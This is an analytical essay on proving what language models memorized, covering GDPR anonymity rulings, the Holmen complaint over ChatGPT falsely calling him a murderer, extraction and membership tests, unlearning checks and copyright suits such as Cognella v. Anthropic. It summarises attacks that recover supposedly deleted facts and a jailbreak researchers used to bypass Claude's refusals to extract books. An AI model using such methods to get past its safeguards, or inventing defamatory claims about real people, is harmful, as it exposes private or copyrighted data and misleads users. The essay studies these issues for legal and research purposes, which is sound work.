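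It is hard for any test to show that the risk is insignificant for every person. Suppose a developer picks 1,000 people at random from the training data, tries to extract their phone numbers and recovers none. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be 30,000 people if the data covered 10 million. The board acknowledges that passing a set of attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. However, if the developer's documents do not show that it took effective measures, an authority may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule for that reason alone.

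Critics object to the opinion from both sides. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, goes further than the board's cautious wording and argues that a model that has memorized personal data could itself be personal data, even if the data was public. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, a law firm's commentary, says the opinion's language is so dense and qualified that national authorities may apply it differently, and that the tests the board relies on are still being actively researched. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position, treating the prompt as the means of identification, so the answer depends on which prompts are likely in each application.

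The French authority, CNIL, has turned the opinion into a procedure. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) sets out how developers can decide whether the GDPR covers their model. In an accompanying chart, CNIL (2026) tells them to run attack tests in most cases, for each type of personal data. If the risk is not insignificant, they can apply the GDPR to the model or enclose it in a system with strong protections against extraction. CNIL's *PANAME* describes a shared software library for such tests, which the authority planned with three partners. Common tests would make it harder for a developer to choose only attacks that fail.

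### Personal for one company, anonymous for another

The Court of Justice had not ruled on language models when the Hamburg authority wrote, but a judgment it issued in September 2025 affects the argument. An EU banking agency had replaced the names on comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors with codes, then sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the court's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), data coded in this way is not personal data for everyone in all cases. If Deloitte could not realistically identify the commenters, the comments could be anonymous for Deloitte but still personal data for the agency. The court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it.

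On this reasoning, the same weights could be personal data for a developer that has the corpus and can run any attack, yet anonymous for a customer who sees only filtered answers. The difference matters less for an open-weight model, since everyone who downloads it can try to extract data. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) also makes anonymity depend on who holds the data. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) explains that information can be anonymous either because it does not relate to a person or because nobody can identify the person it relates to. The Hamburg authority relies on the first ground, so the court's focus on identification does not refute its position.

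Lawmakers may still change the rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* statement urged lawmakers to reject the change, saying it went beyond the court's rulings. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed in October 2026 on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition. In *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027.

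The member states also want to write into the GDPR that companies may rely on a "legitimate interest" to use personal data for developing and running AI without consent. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make almost any such use lawful. If noyb is right, proof that a developer trained on someone's data would lose much of its value, because the training would usually be legal. Complaints about false outputs would depend on other parts of the GDPR.

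### The evidence in the Holmen case

Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case shows that a privacy complaint may require little proof about a model's training. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) relies on a saved conversation in which ChatGPT described Holmen as a convicted murderer. It alleges that OpenAI breached its duty to keep personal data accurate, which does not depend on where the falsehood came from. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to consider a fine.

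There is little evidence of how the story arose. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was off and that other accounts had produced the same answer, but it published no proof of the second claim. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that the outlet could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. Without the full chat history, outsiders cannot rule out that an earlier prompt influenced the answer.

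The true details in the answer suggest but do not prove that the model had stored information about Holmen. His name is Norwegian, and Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. Suppose that a model guessing from the name would get the town right one time in ten, and the three sons one time in twenty. It would then get both right once in 200 attempts, or about 50 times if 10,000 people asked about themselves. noyb also says that the age gap between the boys in the story resembles the one between Holmen's own sons. That makes coincidence less likely, but people tend to notice and report the most striking matches.

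The source of the details matters more for the remedy. OpenAI could try to remove facts about Holmen if the weights contain them, but if the model generated a false story to fit his name, there is nothing about him to delete, and making it answer accurately might require training it on his data. Jansen considers such answers new inventions rather than copies of false training data. noyb filed the complaint in Norway and argued that OpenAI's Irish office had no real control over the model, but Jansen reports that Ireland's data protection authority was handling it in October 2026.

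An earlier noyb complaint, from 2024, was about a wrong date of birth. According to heise, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts. Blocking the output might be enough under the Hamburg view. Under the board's approach, the model would still not be anonymous if someone could extract the person's data from it despite the block.

### A phone number and an employer

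An imaginary private person, Anna Berg, has her eight-digit phone number and employer listed on one old web page. The two facts require different evidence because a phone number, unlike an employer, is nearly random.

Suppose anyone could predict the first two digits of a woman's eight-digit number, leaving a million possibilities. A chatbot without web access then gives the right number in one of 20 answers, and no prompt contained it. The chance of getting it right at least once in 20 random guesses is about 20 in a million, so random digits can show memorization without the usual minimum of 50 matching tokens. The answer does not show which page the number came from, but most privacy claims do not require that.

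A tester with the model's token probabilities can find weaker traces. She compares the probability of the real number after "Anna Berg's phone number is" with that of 999 random numbers that start with the same two digits. If the phone company assigned the number at random, it works like a planted canary, and a model with no information about it would rank it first with a probability of 0.001. The tester should also repeat the comparison with other names. If the number also ranks first after those names, the model may have learned a widely published number without connecting it to Berg. The test is unsuitable for numbers that customers chose.

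It is much harder to show that the model learned Berg's employer from her page. Suppose the local hospital employs 30% of the workers in her town, and the model names the hospital when given her name and town. A model trained on her page might do so 90% of the time, but a guess would be right 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 3, which raises a 10% starting probability that the model was trained on her page to 25%. Asking about invented people in the same town would show how often the model guesses the hospital.

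Models can also infer such facts from text the user supplies. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave language models comments by real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and occupation. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and one of its top three guesses was right up to 95%. In their example, a model can use general knowledge about Melbourne, without any record of the person, to locate someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver associated with the city. The board cites this work and says personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because it is "statistically inferred". An inferred employer can therefore raise a privacy problem even though it does not prove that the model was trained on the person's data.

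| Method | Berg's phone number | Berg's employer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without web access | Strong evidence if the digits are right | Weak, since the model may guess |
| Ranking against alternatives | Strong, even if the chatbot never gives the number | Weak, because some employers are likelier than others |
| Membership test on the web page | Seldom reliable for one page | The same |
| Feature or neuron that responds to her name | Does not reveal the number | Does not reveal the employer |
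| Training data attribution | Needs the corpus, where a search would find the number | May help to explain an answer if the corpus is available |

A feature tied to Berg's name does not show where the model learned it, but the feature might still matter legally, since singling someone out is a step toward identifying her. *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* summarizes the French authority's position that nobody can currently identify a person from stored weights without additional information. Here that information is Berg's name, which the tester supplies.

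### Neurons that affect private details

In *DEPN*, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons linked to memorized private details, such as phone numbers. They trained the language model BERT on emails from the energy company Enron. To score each neuron, they raised its activity from zero to its normal level in small steps and added up the effect on the probability of a private detail. Setting the highest-scoring "privacy neurons" to zero made the details harder to recover and left the model's general performance largely intact.

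Newer work targets the connections between components. *PATCH* (Hughes et al., 2025) edited the pathways that contribute to leaks, and the share of personal details that an attack recovered fell by up to 65%. This protection is useful, but at least a third of the original leakage remained, which would not satisfy someone entitled to have a particular number erased.

Calling these units privacy neurons suggests that they contain the data, but ablation alone cannot establish that. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) tested a related assumption on general facts. The researchers found that they could change a fact by editing layers other than the ones where a standard method had located it, and that the location did not help predict which layer would be best to edit.

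### Checking that a model has forgotten someone

Filters, trained refusals and web search can all stop a chatbot from revealing personal data without removing anything from its weights. An authority checking whether data has been erased should therefore at least test the model without its filters and search tools.

Tests that use a model's weights find more than tests that don't. Patil and colleagues (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, edited models to delete facts and then tried to recover them. One attack read candidate answers from the activations in the model's middle layers, and another reworded the question. Against a leading editing method, the attacks recovered supposedly deleted facts 38% of the time. The 38% includes cases in which the right answer was one of several candidates the attacker proposed.

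Further training is a harsher test of whether facts have been removed. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning methods had supposedly removed, then tested them on the others, which could not be guessed from the first group. The retraining restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before the removal. Since it did not supply the missing facts, they must have survived in the weights. Both studies used general knowledge rather than private phone numbers, which usually appear less often in training data and may be stored less firmly.

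The ranking test can check many erasures at once. Suppose a developer says it has deleted the phone numbers of 500 people. If the deletion worked, about five of the numbers should rank in the top 1% of their random alternatives. If 60 do, the deletion has failed for many of those people, even if the chatbot never outputs any of the numbers. For one person, a number that ranks first among 1,000 is good evidence that some trace of it remains. A rank of 400th is consistent with successful deletion but does not prove it.

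Internal tests are better than chatbot answers at exposing a failed erasure, but they cannot prove that an erasure is complete. The tester also needs the deleted data. Berg can supply her own number, but a developer that keeps a list of erased numbers for later audits still holds personal data. Retraining the model without her page would be much more convincing, though other pages might still contain her number and the cost would be disproportionate to a single request. A new model trained on a corrected corpus will eventually replace the old one, but people who have downloaded an old open-weight model can keep using it.

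### When proof discloses something private

For some datasets, proof that a person's record is included reveals more about them than any passage the model could output. If a hospital trains a model only on the records of HIV patients, a reliable membership test would disclose a patient's diagnosis. The patient could use the test to prove that the hospital used her record, but an insurer or employer with a copy of that record could run the same test. Shokri and colleagues tested their original membership inference attack on Texas hospital discharge records. The attack classified more than 70% of records correctly when half of them were in the training data.

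Privacy protection and training data proof therefore pull in opposite directions. The board singles out differential privacy as a protective technique. In its usual form for model training, it limits how much any one record can affect each step and adds random noise. For a test of whether a model was trained on a patient's record, the basic version guarantees that

P(flagged | trained on her record) ≤ e^ε × P(flagged | not trained on it),

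where a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.5, the factor is about 1.65, so a test with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 1.65% of the patients whose records the hospital used. A positive result would raise a starting probability of 10% to no more than about 15%. No probe or feature analysis of the finished model can beat this limit, because the guarantee covers anything that anyone could compute from the weights. A patient who wants to know whether a well-protected model used her record would have to ask the hospital for its own records.

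## How open research becomes evidence against its makers

Claimants often build a case against an AI developer from material that researchers or developers published for other purposes. In May 2026 Cognella, a California publisher of university textbooks, sued Anthropic for copying its books to build Claude. The complaint cites the documentation of an open dataset to connect the books to Claude's training. It also cites two extraction papers to allege that Claude's weights contain near-verbatim copies of the books.

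### Cognella's evidence

The argument about training has three steps. Cognella says public metadata show its titles in several pirate collections, including Books3. Books3 made up about 12% of The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2020 for anyone to use. The court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* found that Anthropic downloaded Books3 in 2021.

Cognella also relies on The Pile's datasheet, EleutherAI's record of the dataset's contents and sources. The datasheet describes Books3 as "almost entirely comprised of copyrighted works" and traces it to Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Cognella cites this to argue that the books' pirated origin was publicly known and that Anthropic knew or should have known of it. It also quotes Shawn Presser, who compiled Books3 and told *The Atlantic* that without it only OpenAI could do what OpenAI was doing. EleutherAI itself published these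 facts about Books3's origin, while the writers suing OpenAI had to rely on company records and employees' statements to trace the datasets "Books1" and "Books2" to a pirate library.

To support the allegation about the weights, Cognella cites the experiments of Ahmed and colleagues on commercial chatbots and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* by Liu and colleagues. Four of its five percentages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet match those of Ahmed and colleagues. The fifth, for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, is 92.3%, while the researchers report 95.8% for their best run. Cognella also cites their paper with a different title, year and list of universities. The table shows the researchers' figures, including three that Cognella left out.

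| Book | Share extracted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Cited by Cognella | Still in US copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | Yes | No |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.8% | Yes | Yes |
| *1984* | 95.5% | Yes | Yes |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | Yes | No |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | Yes | Yes |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | No | Yes |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | No | Yes |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | No | Yes |

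Cognella presents its five examples as copyrighted books, but two are out of copyright. It mentions "repeated prompting" without explaining that Ahmed and colleagues needed a jailbreak to get past Claude's refusals. The researchers mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily, and they expressly make no general claims about how much of other books anyone could extract. Cognella nevertheless concludes that Claude stores recoverable copies "at extraordinary scale".

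Liu and colleagues tested only further-trained models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, not Claude. They described the presence of 80 of their 81 test books in pirate collections as "strong circumstantial evidence" that the models had learned from complete copies. Cognella also overstates this finding by writing that it "confirms" the models did so.

Cognella does not claim that either team tested one of its titles. The two teams mostly discuss results for famous novels and other bestsellers. A nursing textbook is probably more like *Sandman Slim*, of which even Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost nothing. The papers are good evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stored a few famous books nearly whole, but weak evidence that any Claude model stores Cognella's books.

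This weakness may not matter much to the lawsuit. Cognella's main claims concern downloading and sharing pirated files, and it argues that this copying was illegal whether or not Anthropic trained on a particular book. Judge Alsup took a similar approach to Anthropic's pirate library in *Bartz*.

The case is before Judge Rita Lin, according to Law360's docket, *Cognella, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026). A search did not find Anthropic's answer, but the company has answered similar allegations by the author Daniel Gilbert. PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026) reports that Anthropic admits downloading books from two pirate libraries, LibGen in 2021 and PiLiMi in 2022, including at least part of Gilbert's book. Anthropic also says that it stopped a training run in 2022 to remove those libraries' books, and asks the court to declare its copying fair use. If later training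 runs also left those books out, Cognella's argument about training would depend more heavily on Books3, the collection that EleutherAI documented.

### What researchers say about the use of their work

Cooper is a co-author of the chatbot study, and Cognella's complaint lists Cooper as the study's first author. The critique of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* was published in September 2026, four months after Cognella sued. In it, Cooper explains going public because of approaches from prospective plaintiffs. Cooper had received a draft of the paper from its lead author in March and had raised some of the problems privately. Cooper stresses that the criticism is not a position on fair use or any particular lawsuit.

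Cooper also says that a growing share of research on copyright and AI comes from people with a personal stake in the lawsuits, and that many recent papers rest on misconceptions about memorization. Cooper attributes some of these to honest mistakes and others to sloppiness or a wish to see one side win. Correcting them has taken so much time that Cooper is "taking a step back for now" from starting new work in the area.

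Nicholas Carlini, who led several of the first studies to extract training data from models, gave a similar warning a year and a half earlier. *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* (Carlini, 2025) explains that he looks for private information such as phone numbers, not for creative works. He also searches for the worst case and reports only a minimum for how much a model memorized. In a 2020 study, for example, his team checked only 1,800 candidate passages from GPT-2 by hand and found that a third of them, 600, were memorized. Some people wrongly cite 600 as the total that the model memorized out of billions of training examples.

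Both sides misuse figures from extraction research. Carlini's team tested 350,000 of Stable Diffusion's training images, generated 500 pictures for each, and found 109 copies, or about 1 per 3,200 training images. One legal filing instead compares the 109 copies with all 175 million generated pictures, a rate of 1 in 1.6 million, to argue that extraction largely fails. Carlini considers even the 1 in 3,200 figure a poor guide to copyright, because a search for copyrighted art might have found many more copies. Getty Images cited the same study against Stability AI, although none of the copies the researchers found were of Getty's pictures.

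Carlini thinks judges have handled his work better than lawyers have. Programmers who sued over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, cited his finding that larger models memorize more. The judge was not persuaded because the study did not focus on Copilot or concern the programmers' code. The judge also quoted the study's observation that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations". In a lawsuit by artists, the website DeviantArt argued that the figure of 109 images made the claim implausible. The judge declined to dismiss the case on that basis, because the artists disputed what the sample showed and the study was only one part of their allegations.

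Under the reasoning in the Copilot case, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* should count for little in Cognella's lawsuit, since it covers neither Anthropic's model nor Cognella's books. The study by Ahmed and colleagues is more relevant because it tested a Claude model. Judge Lin might accept it as one allegation among several at the start of the case, as the judge did in the DeviantArt case, and still give it little weight later. Carlini advises lawyers to collect their own evidence rather than cite papers written for another purpose.

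### Interpretability papers as the next exhibits

Some people already want to use interpretability research as evidence against AI developers. The Final Column's *AI Litigation*, a page of advice for plaintiffs' lawyers, builds a strategy on Enkhbayar's study of GPT-2 neurons that respond to Herman Melville's prose. It advises lawyers to hire interpretability experts to repeat the study on the client's books, and to demand the developer's weights, activation data and training logs. It also suggests that a jury would find pictures of neurons "dedicated to copying your client's unique voice" more compelling than a technical explanation from the defense.

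The study does not support this strategy, since it did not test whether GPT-2 was trained on Melville's story. The advice treats the neurons as proof that the model copied "copyrightable style", but copyright does not protect style as such. Disabling some of the neurons improved the generated prose, which is the study's most inconvenient result for this strategy, yet the advice presents it as further damage to the developer's defense.

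The site is anonymous, so the page shows only that someone thinks the strategy is worth promoting, not that any lawyer has followed it. Enkhbayar's is the only name at the top of the page, so a hurried reader could easily mistake the legal advice for the researcher's own opinion.

A regulator has already used interpretability research in a legal argument that favors developers. In a paper arguing that language models store no personal data, the Hamburg data protection authority cited Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge experiment, which was not designed to answer a legal question.

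The field's vocabulary makes such misreadings more likely. Researchers write about "privacy neurons" and features for copyrighted text. These are convenient names for units that passed a statistical test, but in a complaint they sound like places where the model keeps stolen material. A claimant who searched the literature for "copyright" and "neurons" would find many phrases to quote, whether or not the experiments behind them had a control.

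A published paper can also draw its authors into a lawsuit between other people or companies. In American courts, a party can use a subpoena to demand documents or testimony from people outside the case. A judge may cancel a subpoena that seeks the opinion of an expert neither side hired, but the researcher may need a lawyer to ask the judge to cancel it.

### Documentation as a starting point for lawsuits

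Anyone can examine an open-weight model without asking its developer. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* regenerated a Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B with about 100 lines of standard code. Unlike the developer of a closed chatbot, Meta could not filter the output or withdraw the model from people who had already downloaded it.

Documented training data gives claimants a similar advantage. Several lawsuits start from a developer's own description of what it used:

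- Apple listed The Pile and another open dataset, RedPajama, as sources for its OpenELM models. Both had included Books3, and authors are now suing the company.
- Nvidia named The Pile as training data for some of its published language models. Authors cite it in a lawsuit that survived a motion to dismiss in May 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions.
- Google announced in 2022 that it had trained its image generator Imagen on LAION-400M, a public list of 400 million captioned images. Ballard Spahr (2024), a law firm, explains that the list contains links rather than pictures, so artists argue that Google must have copied the pictures to train on them. The artists' complaint describes these as images that Google "has admitted copying".

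The authors' lawsuit against Databricks allows a comparison within one company. MosaicML, which Databricks bought in 2023, had published the mix of data behind its MPT models, including the book portion of RedPajama. Databricks published no similar list for its later DBRX models, and the authors' claim about DBRX went ahead only after they obtained more facts.

Basing a claim on a public dataset can also limit what the claimant gets to see. In the artists' lawsuit against Midjourney and other companies, the copyright claim rests only on the public LAION datasets. Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025) describes a dispute over whether this meant Midjourney had to hand over only the LAION data, rather than all the datasets it had used. Artists whose pictures appear only in an undisclosed dataset may not know they have a claim.

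The risk extends to universities and to companies that host open models and data. EVOX Productions, which sells photographs of cars, sued Stanford and three other institutions over the alleged use of its pictures in AI training. BYU Copyright Blog's *The Race Isn't Over* reports that in July 2025 the court dismissed part of the case against Stanford and let part continue. Stanford's defense includes fair use for research and scholarship, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Was ImageNet offered illegally?* (2026). In July 2026 EVOX sued again, naming Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models and datasets, along with Stability AI and Runway.

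These cases do not prove that openness makes a lawsuit more likely. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) listed 113 lawsuits in late May, and an updated version listed 139 by the end of August. Many of them name OpenAI or Anthropic, which publish neither their main models' weights nor full lists of their training data. A wealthy company with a popular product will attract claims however little it discloses. Documentation mainly affects how soon a claimant can name the dataset and how much they must guess.

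### Research that people have withheld

EleutherAI argues in *The Common Pile v0.1*, a 2025 blog post announcing a new dataset, that lawsuits "have not meaningfully changed data sourcing practices" but have "drastically decreased" developers' transparency. In a passage of the post quoted in *EleutherAI releases massive AI training dataset of licensed and open domain text*, the group adds that researchers at some companies had told it that lawsuits were why they could not release their work on training data. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* notes that both companies and public-interest organizations commonly give the threat of litigation as a reason for sharing less.

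The clearest documented loss is The Pile. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* reports that it went offline under pressure from rights holders. Many of the better-controlled experiments on membership and memorization used models trained on The Pile, because researchers knew its contents and had a random split between training and test documents. Taking it offline protected authors from further copying but made it harder to check the methods they might use in court.

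The evidence that companies have withheld research is weaker. EleutherAI's account is secondhand and does not name the researchers or the studies, and the group has an interest in open data. The general decline in transparency also has other causes. In March 2023, months before authors first sued it, OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons for publishing nothing about GPT-4's training data. If the authors are right about "Books1" and "Books2", OpenAI was already hiding the source of its books in 2020.

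Cooper's withdrawal is documented, but it is a loss of expertise. Cooper attributes it to the constant work of correcting misconceptions and the influence of litigation on the field, does not mention any fear of being sued, and has not withheld any results. If others feel the same way, courts will have fewer careful researchers to explain memorization, even if no company hides anything.

Developers have a legal incentive to hold back interpretability research, though it is still only a prediction that they will. A company that publishes a feature for one novelist's characters gives her lawyer something to quote, and gains little by choosing that example over a bridge or a programming error. However, keeping such a study secret protects the company only until someone sues, because a court can order the company to hand over internal research. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against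 running the experiment at all, or might direct it in preparation for litigation, which can keep the results confidential. Outsiders would have great difficulty detecting either effect, because they cannot see which studies a company decided not to run or kept confidential.

### The claimants' side

Rights holders have a good answer to complaints about chilled research. They rarely have any other evidence at the start, because only the developer knows what it copied. If judges disregarded datasheets and published experiments, a developer could defeat many valid claims by saying nothing. EleutherAI's statement that lawsuits did not change how companies obtain data also suggests that voluntary openness never protected authors much.

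Lawsuits have also produced disclosures. Anthropic's admissions about Gilbert's book came in a court filing rather than a research paper. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), the company told the court in the song lyrics case that it had to collect essentially all the text on the public web to build a general-purpose model. Claimants against OpenAI obtained records that the company had never intended to publish. Lawsuits may have led companies to disclose less voluntarily while forcing them to disclose more under oath, although much of what they disclose under oath stays sealed.

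Closed models can also be tested. On December 4, 2026, Encyclopaedia Britannica sued Anthropic in Delaware over nearly 100,000 copyrighted articles. Entangled Text's *Encyclopaedia Britannica sues Anthropic* (2026) reports that the complaint cites near-verbatim output from two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.7. Britannica tested the defendant's models on its own works, as Carlini recommends, which makes its evidence much more relevant than Cognella's. It must still distinguish text the models memorized from text they retrieved. Claude wrote one of the cited answers with the help of a web search, so any copied passage in it may have come from the web page rather than the weights.

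The research that claimants cite also helps defendants. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, before any further training, never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words from any of their 81 test books. A company could cite that result to show that its safeguards work in ordinary use. Most of the extraction attempts by Ahmed and colleagues recovered 10% of a book or less, and Huang and colleagues showed that a model can complete a formulaic text it was never trained on. A developer that discouraged all such research would also lose this evidence for its defense.

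Disclosure laws reduce the advantage of secrecy. The EU's AI Act requires developers of both open and closed general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template includes the names of large public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, but not a list of works. Since January 2026, California has required developers to post a general description of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. If the developer of a closed model has to name The Pile, a claimant gains the same starting point that Apple and Nvidia provided voluntarily. But an accurate summary may still be too general to show whether the developer used a particular textbook.

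### Protecting research without hiding evidence

In one version of a research safe harbor, developers promise not to sue or ban outsiders who test their models in good faith. This would help researchers like Ahmed and colleagues, who used a jailbreak and might otherwise fear breaking the terms of service. It would not stop a publisher from citing the results, and it would not help a developer that releases its own data.

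The law could instead limit how a developer's published research is used against it. American evidence law has a comparable rule for repairs. If a shop mends a broken step after a customer falls, the customer generally cannot use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. A similar rule could stop claimants from using a published safety study as an admission of liability. Authors would still need to be able to prove the underlying facts by demanding the training records or running the same test. Otherwise a company could publish damaging facts to keep them out of court. Even a narrow rule would take useful evidence from authors who have little other evidence, so it is hard to justify until there is better proof that developers are withholding research.

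Court-appointed experts would address a different weakness in the evidence, that each side cites the papers that favor it. American judges can appoint their own expert and make the parties pay. An independent expert in Cognella's case could choose a sample of its textbooks, test the relevant Claude models on them, and run the same test on comparable textbooks published after the models were trained. Unlike either published paper, the results would bear directly on the claim that Claude's weights hold Cognella's books. Finding an independent expert would be difficult because the field is small and many of its leading researchers have worked for developers, advised litigants or taken a public position.

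Confidential inspection gives claimants access without forcing developers to publish anything. But it is available only after a lawsuit has begun, so it cannot replace the public documents that let a claimant file one. When experts test unreleased models under a protective order, their findings also stay secret, so other researchers cannot check the experts' controls and the next claimant has to start again. A judge could partly solve this by ordering the experts to publish their method and error rates while keeping the developer's data secret.

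Disclosing funding is the simplest reform. Cooper calls disclosing the source of funding and potential conflicts of interest "a bare minimum requirement". It would help a judge decide how closely to examine a paper, but it cannot show whether the paper is right, because an expert paid by one side can run a sound negative control that a neutral researcher omits.

Researchers can also state the limits of their work more prominently. Ahmed and colleagues did so, and Cognella's lawyers still left those limits out. But such statements can help later, when the other side and the judge read the paper. In the Copilot case, the judge used the study's own words to explain why it did not help the programmers. An extraction paper would be harder to misuse if the researchers used its abstract to name the models tested, explain how they chose the works, and report the failures next to the best result.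 In an interpretability paper, they should also state whether anyone established that the model was trained on the work in question, and whether the same feature or neuron responds to works that the model cannot have seen.
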